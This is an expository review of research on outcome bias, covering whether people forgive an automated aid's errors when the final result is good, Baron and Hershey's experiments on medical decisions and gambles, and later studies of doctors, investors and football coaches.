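# Outcome bias in trust: do people forgive an automated aid's errors when the final result is good?

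## Aid errors, final outcomes and trust

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision or advice as better or worse because of how things turned out, when the outcome adds no information about its quality. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, at first by asking people to rate doctors' decisions and gamblers' choices. More recently, a few researchers have looked for it in how people treat automated aids. An automated aid is a system, AI or simpler, that advises a person on a task but leaves the final decision to them. When an aid is wrong but the task still ends well, people seem to lose less trust in it than when the same kind of error ends badly. The direct evidence comes from a few small laboratory studies, and people who react this way may not be making a mistake.

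In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) introduce the problem with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who are medically identical. Both have found blood in their stools, and a clinical decision system puts both at very low risk of colon cancer and advises against a colonoscopy. The system is wrong both times. Mark, a hypochondriac with full insurance, asks for a colonoscopy anyway. It finds cancerous polyps, and removing them saves his life. Brian is short of money and skips the colonoscopy, and soon afterwards he learns that he has colon cancer.

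Both men now have reason to trust the system less, but should Brian's trust fall further than Mark's? The system had the same evidence in each case and made the same mistake. The men differed in money and temperament, neither of which affects how well the system detects cancer. Yet Brian got the late diagnosis, and it would be odd if he felt no worse about the system than Mark did. Yang and colleagues tested a much lower-stakes version on 75 adults, using a picture-memory task, and found that people lost less trust in the aid after an error if their own final answer was right.

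An aid error here is wrong advice from the aid, whatever happens afterwards. The final outcome is how the task ends after the person follows or rejects the advice. Advice can be right or wrong and the outcome good or bad, which gives four combinations.

| | Good final outcome | Bad final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | The system warns of cancer; the patient has the colonoscopy and doctors catch it early | The system warns of cancer; the patient ignores the warning and falls ill |
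| Wrong advice | The system misses the cancer; the patient has the colonoscopy anyway (Mark) | The system misses the cancer; the patient goes without (Brian) |

The bottom row is the most interesting. Mark reached his good outcome by overruling the aid. In a task with one right answer, such as saying which of two pictures one has seen before, a person given wrong advice can succeed only by overruling it. In medicine or investing, a person can also follow wrong advice and get a good result by luck.

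Mark knows about the error because the colonoscopy that saved him also showed that the system had missed something. His is a harmless error, one that the user knows about and that did not spoil the final outcome. Suppose a third patient takes the same wrong advice, but his cancer grows too slowly to trouble him, and he dies at ninety of something else without ever learning he had it. This is a masked error, one that the user never learns about, often because the final outcome was good. The third patient may go on trusting the system completely, but he has not forgiven the error. People can only discount an error they have noticed, so a test of outcome bias needs harmless errors. Incorrect reassurance, which will matter later, is an aid error that tells users their own wrong answer is right. People seldom change an answer that an aid has just confirmed, so this kind of error tends to carry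 through to the final outcome.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), which repeats with 692 people an experiment that originally had 20, describes outcome bias as rating decisions more favourably when they succeeded than when the same decisions failed. This description omits the condition that the outcome adds no information. The omission does no harm in an experiment where the people judging already have all the relevant facts. When they don't, the outcome can tell them something about the quality of the decision, so the description would count many sensible judgements as bias.

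Baron and Hershey (1988) reported the original experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, where they also worked out when an outcome ought to count. They divide information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision maker knows when making the decision. Judge Information is what only the evaluator knows when judging it; in the cases that interest Baron and Hershey, this is the outcome. Joint Information is what both know.

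An example they take from a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb shows why the division matters. A nurse leaves a bed railing down and the patient falls out of bed. A reader who knows only this may judge the nurse more harshly than if the patient had slept safely, and may be right to, because the fall suggests that the patient was confused or restless, which the nurse could see at the time and the reader could not. The reader is using the outcome in place of missing Actor Information. Once the reader knows everything the nurse knew about the patient, the fall adds no relevant information, and a reader who still judges the nurse more harshly because of it is showing outcome bias.

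At the other extreme, the judge knows only the outcome. Baron and Hershey write that a reasonable first guess is then that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions, and governments do not usually hold inquiries into policies that turned out well. Baron and Hershey suspect that the bias arises because judging by results is useful when there is little other information, and people keep doing it even when they have all the information they need.

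An outcome can also be useful to somebody who faces a series of similar decisions. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. If I do not know how many of the cards are red, I learn something about the rest by drawing one. I learn nothing from a draw if I know that the deck is ordinary and I put each card back and reshuffle. In the first case, the outcome is a good reason to choose differently next time, but it does not make the earlier choice worse.

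The user of an automated aid faces a series of similar decisions, so it makes sense to learn from them how often the advice is right. Each piece of advice that the user can check against the truth is like a card from a deck of unknown make-up, and Mark and Brian have each seen one black card from the same deck. Brian lost money on his, but it is no better evidence than Mark's about the rest of the deck. This argument assumes that the user knows the advice was wrong. A user who cannot check the advice can judge it only by the outcome, so a bad outcome is then a fair, if weak, reason to trust the aid less.

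Hindsight bias is different from outcome bias, although the two often occur together. It is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it had been more likely than it seemed beforehand. In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read about a situation, learned how it had ended, and then estimated what probability others who did not know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. Hindsight bias can make evaluations unfair indirectly. If I now think the patient's death was always likely, I will think the surgeon reckless for operating. With outcome bias, I can accept that the risk of death was 8 per cent and still rate the decision lower because the patient died. To isolate this direct effect, Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities.

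Baron and Hershey also distinguished the quality of a decision from blame for its consequences. In earlier studies, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was greater. Baron and Hershey point out that this can be sensible, because it is usually hard to find out what a driver knew, the severity of the damage is some evidence of how careless he was, and punishing serious harm more heavily may set a clearer precedent for others. A person can therefore blame someone more for a worse result without thinking the decision itself was worse. Ratings of trust in an aid could likewise mix judgments of its decisions with blame for their results.

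Researchers disagree about how far they must settle whether judging by outcomes is a bias before they study it. Hershey and Baron complained in 1992 that research on such judgment had not established that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that one can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are wrong to do so. His position suits the experiments on automated aids quite well, because they measure a difference in trust, and deciding whether that difference is irrational takes a separate argument.

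### Trust from trial to trial

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means acting on the aid's advice rather than saying that one trusts it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. People who think they can do the job well themselves are also more inclined to do it by hand.

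People's reported trust in a system can differ widely from how much they rely on it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) cites people who reported high trust in a system but chose manual control, and others who reported little trust but relied on the system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. So if an experiment finds that rated trust fell by five points after an error, we can't infer from this how many more recommendations the person will reject.

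Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Outcome bias would be a problem for calibration because two people with the same aid, and the same record of right and wrong advice, could arrive at different levels of trust, and at most one of them could be calibrated.

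Most early studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. A single reading cannot distinguish someone whose trust is rising from someone whose trust is falling through the same point. Yang and colleagues instead asked for a rating after every trial, converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated the change:

trust adjustment on trial *i* = trust after trial *i* − trust after trial *i* − 1

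Someone who rates the aid at 70 after the eleventh trial and at 65 after the twelfth has a trust adjustment of −5 for the twelfth. The first trial has no earlier rating to subtract, so 40 trials yield 39 adjustments. This kind of measure lets researchers link a change in trust to a particular error and compare the changes after errors that ended well with those after errors that ended badly.

Lee and Moray had already tracked trust in this way in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automatic system. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable, fell considerably after each fault, and then took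 time to recover. Lee and See describe the effect of a fault as exponential, with the largest part felt immediately and the rest spread over later trials.

Lee and Moray modeled these changes in trust as a time series. In their model, trust at a given moment depends on trust a moment earlier, whether a fault has occurred and the plant's output, so the error and the result have separate terms. Almost thirty years later, Yang and colleagues set out to test outcome bias in these trial-by-trial changes, and as far as they know they were the first to do so.

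In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. For one group of 22, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Trust dropped sharply and had not fully recovered after five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. Yang and colleagues also found that errors moved trust more than successes did, with an aid that was wrong on 12 trials out of 40. Surprise at a rare failure may therefore not fully explain the size of the drop, although failures were rare in both this experiment and Lee and Moray's.

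The students' trust ratings slowly recovered, but those who had seen the early failure kept checking. They looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, against 92.0 per cent in a group that had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues think two feedback loops are at work. Correct advice raises trust and makes checking seem less worth the effort, and if nothing bad follows from a skipped check, the user skips more of them. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. The first loop requires only that nothing bad happens, so a masked error can strengthen it just as well as correct advice can.

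A second group of 22 people saw the aid make 20 correct diagnoses before its first error, at the end. Three followed the wrong diagnosis and 19 rejected it. The group's average trust still fell to slightly below its starting level, so it seems an error can greatly reduce trust in an aid even when most users catch it. Three people were too few to show whether those who follow a wrong diagnosis are less forgiving than those who reject it.

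## Medical decisions and gambles: the original five experiments

The idea that people judge an aid less harshly when the final result is good comes from research on how people judge one another. In five experiments published in 1988, Baron and Hershey asked students to rate choices made by physicians, patients, gamblers and a classmate. None of the experiments involved an automated aid, and most of the choices were reasonable risks, not errors. In each case, the students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known.

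### A bypass operation

In the first case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up a job he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Baron and Hershey chose 8 per cent after a pilot study, to make the decision look difficult.

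Students rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. A rating of 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite decision would have been inexcusable, a 1 meant it was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and a −3 meant it was incorrect and inexcusable. The instructions included a reminder to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions, including seven pairs that differed only in the outcome. Their ratings of the physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all seven pairs, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher. Students rated the success higher in 44.3 per cent of pairs, the failure higher in 9.3 per cent, and both equally in the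 rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may understate the effect.

The gap varied a good deal from pair to pair. It was largest, at more than a point, when a physician chose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good overall. It disappeared when a physician ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection. Students rated this decision 1.15 if the treatment worked and 1.20 if it didn't.

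Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not, yet all four had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points on average. These four broke a rule they accepted, apparently without noticing, though eight people is a very small sample.

### Arguments, gambles and future competence

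One possible reason for the bias is that an outcome makes some arguments more salient. When a patient dies during surgery, the risk of death comes to mind as an argument against operating, even if the person judging tries to ignore the outcome. In the second experiment, 41 students rated medical decisions on a wider scale, from −30 to 30, and then rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision. If salience explains the bias, arguments for operating should be rated as more important after a success.

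They did when a physician had decided on surgery but not when the patient had, although the outcome bias was similar in both cases (4.97 and 4.15 points). Baron and Hershey could not account for the difference and concluded that salience was at most a partial explanation.

In the same experiment, the students made a larger mistake of another kind in a case about a cancer test. A woman has a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20 per cent. An X-ray detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of women without cancer. Among 1,000 such women, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, and so would 190 of the 950 without it. A positive result would mean a 17 per cent chance of cancer, which is still too low for treatment. The physician is right to skip the test because neither result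 would lead to treatment.

Students rated skipping the test at −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated ordering it at 16.8 and 11.2, respectively. The outcome changed their ratings by about 6 to 8 points, but they rated ordering the useless test nearly 20 points higher than skipping it, on average, so they would have judged this decision poorly even without knowing the outcome.

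Readers of a medical case may suspect that a real physician would know more than a short description can include. In the third experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles, and told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every result. In one gamble, a man visiting a holiday property can take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so taking it is sensible for anyone who doesn't mind the risk. Students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

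Over the four pairs of this kind, winning raised the rating by 9.91 points, about a sixth of the scale. Students' ratings also depended on how the gamble would have turned out when the man declined it. If he took the certain $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Across the experiment, this effect came to 5.03 points. People who reject an aid's advice likewise sometimes find out later what would have happened if they had followed it.

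The students could still have misunderstood the question, because in everyday speech a "bad decision" is often just one that ended badly. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked students in writing whether the outcome should count, and used only the ratings of those who said it should not. They also asked students to predict each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent), imagining that patients would use these predictions to choose a doctor. The instructions said that hospital staff, not the physician, carried out the procedures, so that nobody could take a death as a sign of poor surgical skill.

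Among 29 students, good outcomes raised the decision ratings by 2.90 points on the 60-point scale. Among the 25 whose competence ratings Baron and Hershey used, good outcomes raised predicted competence by 3.41 points out of 100. Predicted competence is closer to trust, since it concerns what the physician will do next. But the effect on it is rather fragile, because more than half came from one of the six pairs, a heart operation for which two studies gave different risks of death. In that pair, the physician scored 77.8 after a success and 66.2 after a failure. For a liver operation with a known risk, the physician whose patient died scored slightly higher.

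### Letting someone else choose again

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to automated aids, because Baron and Hershey measured whether people would hand over a decision again. It also removed a weakness of the first four, in which students saw both versions of each case and the comparison might have suggested that the outcome was supposed to matter. In the fifth, each student saw only one version.

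The participants were 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. They imagined taking part in an experiment with a classmate, who would make two choices for both of them. The participants could then let the classmate make the next two choices or take over.

Baron and Hershey used a list of prices to measure how willing the students were to let the classmate decide. The list asked whether they would do so if the experimenter paid them $5 extra, if they were paid $3, if they were paid nothing, or if they had to pay $5 themselves. A student who would hand over the choice only if paid $2 is less willing than one who would pay $1 to hand it over. The students completed the list once before they knew anything about the classmate's choices, and again after reading about the choices and their results.

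Each choice was between two decks of cards. A red card would win $20 for each student, and a black card would win nothing. The ordinary deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and both students had checked it. The mystery deck had an unknown mixture, and neither student could look inside. In one version, the classmate chose the mystery deck first and drew a red card. The card went back into the deck, and the classmate switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another version, the classmate made the same choices and lost both times. In the remaining two versions, the classmate chose the ordinary deck first and the mystery deck second, and either won both times or lost both times.

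If every mixture of red and black in the mystery deck is equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing red is one half, the same as for the ordinary deck. It rises to about two thirds after one red card and falls to about one third after one black card. Switching to the ordinary deck therefore lowered the chance of winning from about two thirds to one half for the classmate who had won with the mystery deck, and raised it from about one third to one half for the classmate who had lost. The loser made the better second choice, so students who judged the classmate by the quality of the choices should have been more willing to rely on the loser.

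When the ordinary deck came first, the first card taught the classmate nothing, so the winner and the loser had chosen equally well.

| Order of decks and result | More willing to let the classmate decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, two wins | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, two losses | 2 | 8 | 16 |

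Most students, 67 of the 111, did not change their answers. But of the 44 who did, 38 became more willing after wins or less willing after losses. They did this even when the mystery deck came first, where the loser was the better decision maker.

The result had less effect on their stated opinions. 88 students rated the classmate average as a decision maker. Of the other 23, most of those who had read about losses rated the classmate below average, while those who had read about wins were more evenly divided. Only one student who showed the bias gave the result as a reason, writing "She still beat the odds". Many said that it was all luck. Others, especially those who had read about losses, criticised the classmate for choosing the mystery deck at all, although the winning classmate had chosen it too.

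If users of automated aids behave like these students, asking them about the aid's quality may not reveal a change in their willingness to rely on it. However, the students only imagined the game, with no real money at stake. The classmate also made the choices outright, whereas an automated aid gives advice that its user can check or reject.

### The bypass case 35 years later

The 2023 replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, used only the bypass case. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and planned analyses, publishing them before collecting the data. Each of the 692 online participants read one version of the case, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed.

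On the original scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. They rated the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. After the operation had killed the patient, they still leaned towards calling it the right choice, but much less strongly. The gap between success and failure was 1.36 points for physicians and 0.86 for patients, compared with 0.90 and 0.25 for the same case in 1988.

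Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. It was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The effect may be larger partly because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021), Teovanović and colleagues addressed this problem another way, by having people rate ten decisions and then rate them again a week later with different outcomes.

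The replication may also have exaggerated the effect. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer several questions about the case correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded. This drew their attention to the outcome and may have led them to think they should use it. Some people also objected that the physician should not have been making the decision for the patient. They raised this kind of ethical concern more often after a failure (29 people) than after a success (16), so it may explain some of the harsher ratings after failures.

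The participants also disagreed with Baron and Hershey's students about whether they should take the outcome into account. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the four groups' average answers were between 4.13 and 4.49, so most participants were doing what they thought was right when they let the outcome affect their ratings. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96), which supports the finding that people can show the bias while rejecting it in principle.

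The 1988 argument that people are failing by their own standards rested largely on undergraduates at one university, and the replication weakens it. But ordinary people may not have considered the matter and decided that outcomes are relevant. They were asked whether outcomes are relevant after they had rated the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Only about one in six mentioned the outcome when asked to explain their ratings.

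### Do doctors learn to ignore the outcome?

Doctors might be expected to show less outcome bias than students because they see many good decisions end badly. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested 181 doctors and medical students in the United States. In six short scenarios, a friend turned down a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss. The bet was good when heads paid about $40, neutral when it paid $20 and bad when it paid $15. Three longer scenarios described patients who had chosen surgery.

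Good outcomes raised the ratings of the bets by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. People who showed more outcome bias about bets also tended to show more about surgery, with a correlation of 0.38, so the tendency may be partly a stable trait. On the bets, medical students had an average bias score of 1.8 out of a possible 12, while attending physicians, the most senior group, averaged 0.6.

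Liaw and colleagues suggest that doctors may learn to discount outcomes, or that senior doctors are more confident and less ready to revise a first impression. There is little evidence for either explanation. On the medical scenarios, the difference between levels of seniority just missed statistical significance. These scenarios also involved different patients and operations, so a person's score could reflect views about the surgery as well as its result. The researchers also forgot to say that the coin was fair. Someone who suspected that it favoured heads could reasonably have rated the bet more highly when heads came up.

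The results for age are even more confusing. Liaw and colleagues conclude that outcome bias fell with both age and seniority, but in their regressions older people showed more outcome bias after controlling for seniority. The age data may also be wrong, since a surprising number of medical students said they were 56 or over.

Two later studies of experienced doctors give little reason to think that experience removes the bias. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to judge the care in four cases. They randomly varied whether a doctor read about a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The version without an outcome is a baseline, which the original experiments and the replication lacked. The table gives the percentage of doctors who called the care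 adequate.

| Case and its quality of care, as set in advance | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the effect came from the bad outcome, which made good care look inadequate. In the chest pain case, it came mostly from the good outcome, which made some doctors more forgiving of poor care. The chest pain case is closer to that of an automated aid whose error does no harm, but the difference between 8 and 24 per cent is uncertain because each group had about 60 doctors. In a fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no difference.

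Years of experience did not affect the ratings. Hindsight bias probably contributed to them, because Plaum and colleagues did not tell the doctors how likely a bad outcome was. In the abdominal pain case, doctors estimated that probability at 32.4 per cent if they knew that the patient had done badly, and at 14.9 per cent if they did not know the outcome.

In the other study, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors with an average of 19.5 years in practice marked the work of trainee doctors. In one case, a trainee assumes that a breathless patient has pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or gets worse because of a clot. Over six such cases, supervisors gave the same reasoning an average mark of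 6.26 out of 10 after a recovery and 5.25 after harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average was a pass only when the patient recovered.

About 97 per cent of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, and few mentioned the result, so a trainee reading them would have had little sign that luck had affected the mark. These cases differ slightly from Mark's and Brian's, in which the advice was wrong both times. When the trainee's patient recovered, the diagnosis had been right, though poorly checked.

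### What might cause the bias

Besides salience, Baron and Hershey suggested that people may treat luck as a personal quality. One participant wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions". If luck really were a personal quality, it would make sense to prefer a doctor whose patients had survived. The 1988 experiments did not test whether such a belief caused the ratings.

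Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, came closer to a test, in a game played for real money. One player, the agent, starts with $13, and another, the principal, with $7. The principal wins $6 if a die lands on a winning number. At first only 1 wins, but the agent can make an effort for the principal by buying up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The principal always sees how many numbers the agent has bought, and can then pay to punish the agent, at 25 cents for each dollar taken away, up to $4.

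Once the principal knows how many numbers the agent bought, the roll of the die gives no further information about the agent. Yet principals who saw the roll before deciding took away 67 cents less when they had won, and 36 cents less for each extra number the agent had bought. A lucky roll therefore reduced the punishment almost as much as buying two more numbers. Principals who had to decide before seeing the roll seemed to give more weight to effort, taking away 57 cents less per number, but the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

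Principals who lose may punish the agent because they are disappointed or resent ending up poorer than the agent. To test this, Brownback and Kuhn asked 99 outsiders, who gained nothing from the roll, to pay for punishments out of their own money. A win reduced their punishments by 28 cents, and each extra number reduced them by 20 cents. Disappointment cannot explain these reductions, though it could still add to the reactions of people who lose something themselves, as users of automated aids sometimes do.

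Brownback and Kuhn then showed 100 more outsiders a single round and asked them to guess how many numbers the same agent had bought on average over all 13 rounds. A close guess earned a dollar. The outsiders guessed 0.16 numbers higher when the roll had been lucky, even though they could see what the agent had bought in that round. They seem to have taken a lucky roll as a sign that the agent generally worked harder.

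This supports the idea that outcomes change what people believe about a person's character, but the change in beliefs about the agent's usual effort looks too small to account for all of the punishment. Each extra number that the outsiders saw the agent buy raised their guess by 0.46, so luck changed their guesses about as much as a third of a number would have. It changed the other outsiders' punishments as much as 1.4 numbers would have. The comparison is rough because different people made the guesses and chose the punishments.

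People made little attempt to protect themselves from the bias. When principals could choose whether to see the roll before punishing, about 90 per cent looked when it was free, and 30 per cent looked when it cost 25 cents. Agents seemed to understand the effect better. When they could control what the principal saw, they revealed 85 per cent of lucky rolls and 46 per cent of unlucky ones.

Baron and Hershey favored the explanation that judging by results is a useful rule that people apply too widely. Brownback and Kuhn find their own results consistent with a similar model by Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in which people who can observe effort react as if it were hidden, as it is in more familiar situations. Baron and Hershey also suggested that people may not believe they have been told everything. This is plausible when people read a short story about a physician, but less so when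 the outcome depends on a roulette wheel or a die.

The overly broad rule fits most of these findings, including the students who changed their minds about a classmate while insisting that it was all luck. This explanation is also hard to disprove, because almost any use of an irrelevant outcome could count as an example of the rule. None of these experiments tested it properly, which would require training some people in a setting where results are a good guide to the quality of decisions and others in a setting where they are not, and then comparing the two groups' outcome bias.

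## Managers, investors and players judged by results

Researchers soon looked for outcome bias in organisations too. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, studied how people evaluate military decisions that succeed or fail, and Marshall and Mowen (1993) studied similar evaluations of a salesperson's choice of which client to pursue. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) lists both studies among those that found the bias. The decisions were hypothetical, so people lost nothing by judging them badly. Later researchers studied people who paid real money to those who had invested for them, and coaches whose jobs depended on winning.

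### Paying for an investment before or after the result

König genannt Kersting (2019), in *Essays in Behavioral Finance*, reports three experiments, run with co-authors, on how people judge someone who invests for them. In the first, 134 students in Tilburg, the Netherlands, worked in pairs. One student, the agent, decided how many of the other's 100 points to risk. The points risked had a one in three chance of being multiplied by 3.5 and were otherwise lost. If the agent risked 60 points, the other student, the principal, ended up with 250 after a success and 40 after a failure. The risky investment gained about 17 per cent on average, so an agent could reasonably be either bold or cautious.

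Both students also received a separate 100 points, and the principal could give the agent any number of these as a reward. In 34 pairs, the principal chose the reward knowing only how much the agent had risked. In the other 33, the principal also knew whether the investment had succeeded. The pairs stayed together for five rounds, so principals had a reason to reward the level of risk they wanted next time, but no reason to reward luck.

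Principals who knew the result paid an average of 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure. Those who chose before the draw paid an average of 18.7 for investments that later succeeded and 18.9 for those that later failed. Each point was worth one euro cent, so principals who knew the result paid about 18 cents more for a success than for a failure.

After successes, the reward rose by nearly half a point for every point risked, but after failures it hardly depended on the amount risked. This suggests that the principals were not only sharing their winnings, since they would then also have paid less after a failure when the agent had lost more of their money. However, rewards after failures were already low and had little room to fall. König genannt Kersting also accepts that it can feel wrong to give nothing to someone who has just made you money.

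In the second experiment, which involved no sharing, 297 Americans recruited online imagined that an adviser had invested $10,000 for them on the same terms. The adviser had risked either $1,500 or $8,500, and the investment had succeeded, failed or not yet produced a result. Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision from 1 to 7. Those who knew the result also rated their satisfaction with it separately, so they could say they were pleased with the money without approving of the decision. The table gives the average ratings of the decision.

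| Amount risked | Failure | Result unknown | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4.54 | 4.39 | 5.58 |
| $8,500 | 1.73 | 2.39 | 4.85 |

People who did not know the result disliked the decision to risk $8,500. Those who knew it had succeeded rated it 4.85, slightly higher than others rated the cautious decision without knowing its result. This resembles forgiving an aid for a harmless error, because people accepted a decision they would otherwise have thought poor.

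Success affected the ratings more than failure did. Failure did not significantly change ratings of the cautious decision, and it lowered ratings of the risky one by 0.66 points, though these were already near the bottom of the scale. By contrast, the Dutch doctors who judged the treatment of abdominal pain reacted mainly to the bad outcome. The results may differ because the investment usually failed, so a success was more surprising. König genannt Kersting did not test this explanation by varying the odds.

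### When the agent ignores a request

In the third experiment, principals had to say beforehand what they wanted, because people may not know what they think of an investment until they see how it turns out. The 324 participants, in Heidelberg, first read five labels, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and said what share of a person's money each one meant to them. They then chose one of these strategies for their own €10, and another participant invested it. Half the participants ended up as principals. They saw their original request, the amount invested, the result and their payoff, and then sent the agent one of four messages, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". The table gives their average satisfaction with the decision, on a scale from −2 to 2.

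| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent followed the request | 1.6 (22 principals) | 0.6 (49 principals) |
| Agent did not follow it | 1.1 (26 principals) | −0.2 (65 principals) |

Principals were more satisfied with agents who ignored their request and were lucky than with agents who followed it and were unlucky. Following the request made a statistically significant difference to satisfaction only after failures. This is weak evidence that principals stopped caring about their request once they had won. The difference was still 0.5 points after successes, compared with 0.8 after failures, and only 48 principals saw a success.

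Some principals may not have noticed that the agent had ignored their request. The researchers determined this from what each principal had said the labels meant, but did not tell the principals. Someone who asked for a "balanced" investment may have had only a rough idea of what that meant, and may have given the agent the benefit of the doubt.

Judging by results matters more if it changes what people do next. Lefgren and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Ratner and Herbst offered students two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most students chose the better one. When they chose again, 23 per cent of those who had done badly switched to the worse investment, compared with 2 per cent of those who had done well. An unlucky result can therefore drive people away from an option they had good reason to choose, and the same could happen with a reliable automated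 aid.

### Lucky goals

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely hold a decision constant and let chance determine the result. Business records are particularly hard to interpret. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2001 that companies rewarded chief executives for luck, but König genannt Kersting points out that this happened only where the owners were weak. The payments may therefore reflect the executives' power more than the owners' judgement of them. Sport provides many results that depend largely on chance, and detailed records of what people did afterwards.

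Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the post or crossbar. In The Conversation, they report that 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They compared scoring and non-scoring shots taken from almost the same spot and found no difference in the players' skill or performance. Yet journalists rated the scorers higher, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Luck therefore affected both what people said about a player and how much they relied on him. The scorers did not play better afterwards, so greater confidence does not explain their extra playing time.

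Under economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, an employer who cannot observe effort or skill directly should reward a result only as far as it is likely to reflect them. Coaches and journalists who reward a lucky goal break this rule. According to UTS (2019), the Australian university where Page worked, a lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones, and helped more when it was critical to the match. Coaches know less about a new player, so a single goal may more easily change their minds.

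However, some journalists may rate players on what they contributed to the score, whether or not it took skill, and a goal off the post still counts. Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez (2019), in *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance*, largely avoided this problem by studying matches that ended in a penalty shoot-out. Earlier research had suggested that the winner of a shoot-out does not depend on how well the teams played during the match. They collected reporters' ratings of 1,157 players in 43 matches from the website Goal. Players on the winning side received higher ratings, even when the researchers excluded everyone who had taken part in the shoot-out. The difference remained when they compared the same player's ratings across matches, so it did not arise simply because better players had won.

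### Narrow wins and losses

Coaches also judge their own decisions by results. Lefgren and colleagues measured how often teams passed the ball instead of running with it in 5,661 American football games over 25 seasons. A team's passing rate was more than twice as persistent from one week to the next after a win as after a loss. Keeping a strategy after a win could be sensible, since the win is some evidence that it works, but coaches changed more even after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, when the two give almost the same evidence about the strategy. They also changed how the attack played when it was the defence that had failed.

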